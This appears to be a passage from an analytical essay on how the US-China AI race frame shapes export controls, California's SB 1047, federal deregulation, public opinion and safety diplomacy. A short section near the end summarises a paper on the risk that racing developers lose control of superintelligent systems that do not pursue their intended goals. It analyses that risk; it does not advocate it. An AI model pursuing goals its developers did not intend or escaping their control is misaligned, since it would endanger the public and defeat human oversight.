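The top row of the table covers models, and the bottom row covers chips and compute. Both gaps can exist at once, so a writer can cite whichever suits the argument. Triolo cites China's steady stream of new models to argue that the controls failed, and the H200's age to argue that selling it would do little harm. The reply, arguing the opposite, concedes that Chinese laboratories have built globally competitive models with a fraction of the compute, but treats their shortage of compute as proof that the controls have succeeded.

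People can also support looser controls without believing China has caught up. A commentary in The Washington Times (2026) called the H200 decision sensible but denied that the controls had failed or that China had overtaken the United States. It argued that blocking individual chips matters less when the competition also depends on infrastructure and deployment speed.

Most of these arguments don't address how much a lead is worth. That depends largely on how soon AGI arrives, as in the dispute between Nvidia and Anthropic. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that the leading models have become hard to tell apart and that future progress will come from useful applications, so controls on high-end chips make less sense than they once did.

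Evidence unrelated to the US-China AI gap can also support opposite policies. A 2026 report found hundreds of cases in which Chinese military organisations had tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. Many policymakers took this as a reason to close loopholes. Castro, who runs a research institute whose supporters include corporations, thinks the tightening is counterproductive (*The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, 2026). These attempts show that the Chinese military wants the chips, but not whether stricter rules would stop it from getting them.

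### Why today's gap cannot settle the argument

To know what the controls achieved, one would have to compare two gaps:

effect of the controls = gap with the controls − gap without them

The effect of export controls on America's lead in AI is the difference between the actual gap and the gap that would have existed without them. Testers can measure only the actual gap. Suppose it is seven months. If it would have been three months without the controls, they added four months to America's lead. If it would have been seven anyway, they did not change it. If it would have been nine, they shortened it by two months, which could happen if the chip shortage pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient methods. A newspaper would report the same seven-month gap in all three cases.

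A trend in the gap also can't show whether export controls worked. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes a US lead that some experts put at three years or more in 2022, then at months, and "seemingly" at weeks after Kimi K3. Even if all three estimates were right, the gap might have closed faster without the controls. A widening gap wouldn't prove that the controls worked either, because American companies have also increased their spending enormously.

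DeepSeek's R1 is the most often cited evidence that export controls have failed, but it is a poor test of them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but points out that they did not stop DeepSeek. It attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data (training text that models generate) rather than the most advanced chips. But DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 limits. The H800 does most AI arithmetic as fast as the banned H100 and differs mainly in its slower connections to other chips. Chinese companies could buy it legally until the rules changed in October 2023. R1 therefore shows that the first version of the controls had a serious loophole, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek could have done without those chips.

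### Evidence that bears better on the question

The controls are supposed to reduce the supply of chips, which leaves developers with less compute, which delays their models or limits how many people can use them. Evidence about each of these steps is more useful than the final gap between US and Chinese models, because fewer things other than the controls affect each step.

The evidence is strongest for the first step. Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Research told DW that the controls had hurt China's ability to make chips cheaply and in large numbers. The Asia Society reply reports estimates that the most advanced process at SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, costs 40% to 50% more than the equivalent at Taiwan's TSMC and yields about a third as many working chips. But Khawaja called the policy only partly successful, because many foreign chips still reach China through the grey market and Chinese firms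 can rent computing power abroad.

Triolo argues that the controls will eventually undo this advantage. When a Chinese factory cannot buy American machines, it has to try Chinese ones, and its engineers help the toolmakers improve them. He says some of those toolmakers now compete with American firms outside China. The reply is that Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, long before the broad controls. That shows Beijing would have paid for a chip industry anyway, but not that Chinese factories would have bought Chinese machines while better American ones were available. Triolo's account of incentives seems right, though he doesn't estimate how much the controls sped up the industry's growth.

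The best evidence for the second step comes from times when access to chips changed. In autumn 2026, for example, Z.ai's next flagship model ran late and Moonshot expected slower releases. Before-and-after comparisons come closer to the missing counterfactual than any benchmark does. But safeguards against distillation became stronger at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the delay came from a lack of chips.

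Statements by Chinese developers are useful evidence, though their motives affect how much weight they deserve. DeepSeek's founder has complained about chips, but any executive whose products trail a competitor's may prefer to blame the equipment. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more optimistic. He said at a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about domestic chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. His statement deserves less weight than the DeepSeek founder's complaints because he sells those chips and was speaking to the head of state.

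The compute shortage is easiest to see when Chinese companies serve their users. After the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released its GLM-4.7 model, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it capped daily new registrations for its coding product at 20% of the previous number. The Asia Society reply also cites DeepSeek's frequent service problems. CSIS had predicted in early 2025 that inference would be the bottleneck, so this evidence is more persuasive than an after-the-fact explanation. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) also concludes that H200 sales would help Chinese companies make up for their lack of compute in the short term.

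A shortage of servers in China does not necessarily stop Chinese AI from spreading, though, because foreign companies can download Chinese open-weight models and run them on their own Nvidia chips. The reply's claim that the controls protect American companies' share of the world market is therefore weaker than its claim that Chinese developers are short of compute.

The evidence suggests that the controls have reduced Chinese developers' compute and probably delayed some of their work. It does not show how long the delay was or whether it was worth the cost. Triolo's case is stronger on cost. He says the government did no cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 controls, and cites a New York Fed study that found export controls imposed significant costs on the American firms they were meant to protect.

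Triolo also blames the controls for China's licensing of rare earths, metals that American missile makers need for guidance systems. This claim is harder to accept in full, because Beijing introduced the licences on 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs on most of the world. Triolo says China had been preparing such a system since 2022, so the chip controls may have helped create it, but the tariffs more obviously explain why Beijing used it that week.

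### Whether press coverage moved the decisions

The government announced the original controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so headlines about Chinese chatbots cannot explain them. The October 2023 changes have a simpler explanation than headlines, which is that officials were responding to the chips Nvidia had redesigned.

The administration restricted the H20 about three months after DeepSeek released R1. Alarm over R1 may well have influenced officials, but Triolo explains the restriction by the H20's usefulness for inference. The same administration reversed the restriction within months, while R1 was still famous. Because the coverage of R1 preceded both the restriction and its reversal, it is a weak explanation for either.

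Company lobbying is better documented. Triolo says that Huang and Sacks persuaded Trump to allow H200 sales by arguing that the chip was a generation old. Triolo approves of the decision and works for a consultancy, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the government's public reasoning was close to Nvidia's. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted its under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

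Kimi K3 drew the clearest official reaction to a Chinese model, with Kratsios naming it in his post less than a week after its release. But the investigation of overseas subsidiaries and the May memo came before K3, so the model gave new publicity to an effort already under way. Proposals to ban Chinese models in the United States also predate K3. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) cites an Axios report that K3 had revived earlier attempts by parts of the administration. A week later, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) described the argument spreading through Silicon Valley.

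K3 may have changed Washington's agenda more than its chip rules. Chow lists three policy questions that K3 left, none of them about selling chips to China: how tightly to control access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI.

In these cases, officials reacted to models and companies. Showing that a news story changed a rule would require further evidence, such as a memo or testimony from the people who made the decision. Officials have their own sources, including CAISI's tests, and would have heard about K3 even if no newspaper had mentioned it.

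Public rhetoric may have had more effect in Beijing. American officials defended H20 sales by saying the chips would keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Triolo says Beijing reacted badly and probably advised companies not to buy the chip. If he is right, an argument meant to persuade Americans to accept the sales helped make the policy fail.

### China's draft controls of October 2026

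On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own controls on AI exports. The draft would add 40 technologies to an existing catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. It would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26. The banned technologies include the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data and behind AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. The restricted ones include designs for AI chips built in stacked layers.

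The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. It also exempts access through websites, apps and APIs, so a foreign customer could keep using a Chinese model on Chinese servers. A company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad. Public consultation ran until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers at once.

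AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) put the competition in its headline and described the draft controls as China's latest move to protect tools it considers vital to its contest with Washington. Further down, the article said the commerce ministry also wanted to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. An editor could have led with the misuse concern and produced a story about the stakes. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), summarising a report in the Emirati newspaper The National, focused on the risk to the US-China trade truce and cited trade expert Wendy Cutler's warning that Washington might retaliate.

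Chinese outlets presented the same document as an administrative measure. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) relayed the ministry's position that the revision was routine and not aimed at any particular country. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, called the revision a "necessary step" for national security.

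The Chinese articles still described a rivalry. China Daily called AI "a key battleground in global technological competition". Global Times quoted a professor who complained that certain countries were restricting China's research while forcing China to hand over technology. It also cited analysts who said China had moved from depending on imported technology to exporting its own, which is a claim about China's standing in the race.

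The official account is also hard to reconcile with what China said three months earlier. In July, Xi criticised the "overextension of the concept of national security" in a speech in Shanghai, and state media said that China "does not pursue technological blockades". The exemption for open-source technology reduces the contradiction but doesn't remove it.

The draft was more than a response to American pressure or K3's success. *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) linked the plans to K3's benchmark results in a July headline. But AsiaOne also reported that Anthropic's Mythos had made Beijing worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, which would be a reason to control such models whichever country was ahead.

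The first visible effect was that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, reportedly registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas. The report came on 22 October from an account affiliated with Chinese state television, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). People outside China had already been using DeepSeek's models.

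## How the race frame affects safety policy

Critics of the race frame say it weakens AI safety rules in four steps. Opponents of a rule describe it as a cost to developers, then argue that the cost will slow developers down, and then that the delay will give China the lead. Legislators who fear that lead then dilute or reject the rule. In 2024 California came close to enacting a strict AI safety law, SB 1047, and readers can check each step using the letters and advertisements against the bill.

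### SB 1047

SB 1047 covered the developers of the largest AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm. They would also have needed a way to switch those models off. The State Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9 in August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

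The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, said it would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024). OpenAI, another opponent, told the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would "slow the pace of innovation" (OpenAI, 2024), but didn't estimate how much time developers would lose or say which requirement would delay them. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

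The link to China was weaker. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz's website against the bill warned it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's letter referred several times to America's technological lead but named China only once, in a sentence about the benefits of federal rules. The most concrete loss it described was engineers and entrepreneurs leaving California. It also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren on the risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). China gains nothing when an engineer moves from San Francisco to Texas, so much of the case against the bill was about competition between American states.

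Some objections had nothing to do with competition. In another letter, Democrats on the House Science Committee called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge", which suggests that developers might not have known how to comply.

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) doesn't mention China or a race. Newsom worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but his main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost, without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He was partly objecting that the bill covered too little. He also rejected OpenAI's central argument, saying that California had a role in regulating risks to national security and might need to act alone if Congress did nothing.

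Newsom's veto message does not support the claim that fear of China defeated the bill. He may have had other reasons that he did not publish. Nancy Pelosi and other Californian members of Congress had urged him to veto it.

Concern about national security also led some people to support the bill. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, said it addressed "the most dangerous, near-term potential risks to civil society and national security", according to Payment Expert (2024).

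After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, and Senator Scott Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. Wiener's office said the bill would write into law the safety commitments that companies had already made voluntarily. OpenAI (2025) made its argument about China more explicit in an August 2025 letter to California, which said that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit from them. Newsom signed SB 53 the following month.

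### The race argument in Washington

Federal politicians have used the race argument more openly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. That year, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. Despite these warnings, the moratorium did not become law.

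President Trump's decision to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI fits the four steps better. The White House said the order's requirements would "threaten American technological leadership". A week later David Sacks wrote that the order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. Officials removed a safety policy and gave the race as a reason, although they may have wanted to deregulate anyway.

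In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for such arguments in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach selected passages, most about three lines long, and grouped them by theme. Three ideas recurred in industry witnesses' testimony and in senators' replies: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and what Leach calls "AI nationalism".

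In this study, AI nationalism is the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. For example, William Dally of Nvidia said that Congress had to balance concerns about security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies.

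Leach's category is broader than the race frame. It includes a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman about protecting small companies and researchers, which doesn't mention another country. Coons's concern could also justify more regulation, since a government that wants AI to support democracy may have to set rules for it. When Senator Richard Blumenthal said a pause in AI development was not going to happen, he blamed a commercial "gold rush" rather than China.

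Leach gives examples of each theme but no counts, so the study shows that AI nationalism appeared in the hearings but not how common it was. Its description of the witnesses is also inconsistent. Leach writes that they overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and puts its share at "ten of sixteen", but ten out of 21 would be slightly less than half. The study has no comparison that could show whether the testimony changed what senators were willing to pass.

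### Whether removing safeguards buys security

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that AI raises real security problems and asks whether deregulation solves them. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a country should win first and deal with safety later. For this to work, he argues, three assumptions must all be true:

- Extra speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
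- Reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri disputes the first assumption by citing the fall in America's lead on Arena from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These percentages, like Stanford's 2.7%, depend on an arbitrary zero, so Epoch AI's average lag of seven months is better evidence for his point. With a seven-month lag, any one capability reaches Chinese developers fairly soon, as Abiri says, but the United States could still stay seven months ahead for years if its developers kept advancing.

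Abiri thinks such a short lead is too small to justify giving up safeguards, while someone who values it highly could reply that it leaves no time to spare for rules. The effect of a rule on the lead would be

new lead = old lead − American delay + Chinese delay

If a rule delays American models by two months and has no effect on Chinese ones, a seven-month lead falls to five. If the rule also delays Chinese developers by a month, because the American models they learn from come out later, the lead falls only to six. Neither side in the SB 1047 debate seems to have offered an estimate of this kind.

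Abiri's evidence on delay is mixed. He reports that the British financial regulator's scheme for testing new products cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and that companies completing it received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The first figure compares two kinds of regulation, so it doesn't show how much delay regulation causes compared with having none. The second may reflect the quality of the companies that completed the scheme. Abiri also acknowledges that badly designed rules can be expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

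China's own rules are a more relevant test. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to register and test their models before releasing them to the public. Developers ask each model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, and it must answer at least 90% "correctly" (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026). At first, some companies waited months for approval, and others abandoned generative AI for industrial uses. According to Abiri, the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by about six months.

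Sacks was therefore wrong to imply that China would not restrict its own developers, though China's rules are largely about political content. But a six-month delay is evidence against Abiri's view that the conflict between speed and regulation is mostly illusory. Approvals later became faster, and most leading models passed within weeks once companies knew what paperwork to submit. China had also dropped a proposal for blanket licensing from its draft rules, so its regulators seem to have worried about slowing developers too.

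A related objection is that strict rules in one place push development elsewhere. In a survey Abiri cites, 43% of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Many of them may not move, and they had reasons besides regulation, such as access to capital. The risk of relocation is a stronger argument against a rule in one small country than against one covering the American market, which few AI companies could do without.

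Abiri's third argument, about security, is his strongest. If developers remove safeguards to release a model sooner, criminals and hostile governments can use it too. He expects the model to help them first with cyberattacks and disinformation, then with biological weapons. In the longer term, he fears that competing countries will deploy AGI they cannot control. The argument is a good case against removing safeguards that work, but it doesn't show which ones do.

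### A race to superintelligence

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* considers what could happen if both countries raced to build superintelligence. The first risk is that the country that starts the race may lose it.

The second risk is war. Governments can count missiles but have no reliable way to measure AI capability, so each side could enter a crisis expecting to win. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack its data centres. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that this would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear-armed country over what looks like harmless research.

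The third risk is that people lose control of AI altogether. Developers cannot yet be sure that a very capable system will pursue the goals they intend, and a race would leave less time and money for work on this problem. It would also encourage secrecy and tempt developers to loosen restraints.

Adding competitors makes this worse, because the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose that *n* developers each have an independent probability *q* of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

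1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one makes an error is 41%. If hurried testing doubles each developer's chance of error to 20%, that figure rises to 67%. Real developers share methods and evidence, so their mistakes would probably overlap, which would lower both figures. The same calculation applies to five American companies with no Chinese competitor, so ending the rivalry between the countries would not remove the problem.

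The paper's case is mostly theoretical. It doesn't measure whether companies test their models less when a Chinese competitor gets closer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. It argues that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of that lead for safety. A country seven months ahead could pause for up to seven months at the critical moment without falling behind, which a country with no lead could not do. A lead would also let America press for an international safety regime.

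*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that this plan works only if China does not attack first, and then either accepts American terms or loses a confrontation without doing more damage than America could bear. The plan also requires an American government that cares enough about safety to give up part of its lead.

The lead also belongs to the country, not to any one company. Four American developers were within 25 Arena points of one another in March 2026. If one had stopped for seven months to work on safety, the other three would have passed it long before a Chinese company did. Using the national lead for safety work would require government action or an agreement among the companies. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports some domestic regulation, even though people often use the race to argue against it.

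### The intervention of June 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration intervened in the release of American models despite its promise to win the race. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the government had created one in practice.

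The administration kept two of the country's best models off the market for 19 days, so fear of losing time to China does not always prevent oversight. Rivalry may even have made the intervention easier. Export controls exist partly to keep technology from foreign adversaries, and officials could use them without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. Some companies had also used the rivalry to argue for more government testing. Abiri notes that Anthropic, in its 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, asked that federal agencies be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

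Unlike the intervention, California's SB 1047 would have set requirements in advance that companies and the public could read. In early November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The race frame may therefore incline governments towards confidential security powers over public safety rules. One episode is not enough to establish this, and the administration might have preferred discretion even without a Chinese competitor.

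### What the public prefers

Many Americans want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at six or more out of ten. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that a smaller share, 43%, called it extremely or very important, with Republicans (54%) more likely to say so than Democrats (34%). The two results are closer than they look because RAND's 72% counts ratings as low as six, and only 37% of its respondents chose ten.

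RAND concluded that the public broadly agreed with the White House's framing of AI as a race. But someone can want America to lead and also want strict rules, and the survey questions don't show which matters more to them.

In polls that ask people to choose between AI rules and racing China, respondents have mostly favoured rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter regulation even if it might give China the lead, and more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. Swartz doesn't give the percentages. In Change Research's March 2025 survey, most voters wanted to preserve America's lead and slow China's progress. An earlier poll reported by TIME found large majorities sceptical of racing China without domestic rules.

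Sponsors and wording can affect poll results. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants limits on AI. The poll found more support for "guardrails" than for American leadership, but this doesn't show which people would choose if they had to give up one for the other.

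*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a more careful method, a conjoint experiment, in seven countries. In this kind of experiment, researchers show people policies with randomly varied features, then estimate how much each feature affects support. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for safety held in every country. These results don't show whether hearing about a race would change people's preferences.

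Two other experiments did vary what people heard about the rivalry. In GovAI's 2019 study *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Americans read different arguments about an AI arms race with China. Most had little effect, but one reduced support for more investment in military AI by 27%. The study suggests that talk of an arms race can also make people more cautious, depending on what they hear about its dangers.

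*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* found an effect in the other direction. Researchers reminded some Chinese internet users, chosen at random, of the competition over AI or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, probably because of nationalism. This is the closest experimental evidence that rivalry can weaken people's demand for protection, but it concerns privacy rather than AI safety.

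Neither experiment tested whether a race message changes support for AI safety rules. Researchers could test this by describing SB 1047 to two groups, telling only one that the bill would "let China take the lead", and asking both how they would vote. The polls give some reason to expect a modest effect, since most respondents still supported rules when the question mentioned China. Race arguments may work better on officials, who hear them repeatedly from lobbyists and may feel responsible for any lead the country loses.

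### Safety talks with China

The race frame could harm international agreements more than domestic rules, because an agreement needs both governments to accept limits. Abiri writes that American officials reject strict international caps on frontier models, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore them. China opposes any framework that might contain its progress. Both countries signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, but its only firm commitment, in Abiri's reading, was to meet again.

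People who work on these contacts say race language makes the work harder. A Chinese participant told Samm Sacks that America's AI Action Plan had weakened the case for guardrails in China. Transformer quotes Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, as saying the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at an event on international cooperation, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

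Yet within days The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. Trump and Xi agreed in May to open a dialogue. Hostile language evidently did not stop them from agreeing to talk, though it may limit what either government can concede.

Some cooperation requires little trust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army.

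On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". The G20 includes both China and the United States. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. In early December it was still a proposal.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would also pause advanced AI development. According to the magazine Reason, Casar said in November that his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but a bill would normally still need Trump's signature. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes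 him as saying in September, while playing down calls for a slowdown, "We are leading China, and all others".
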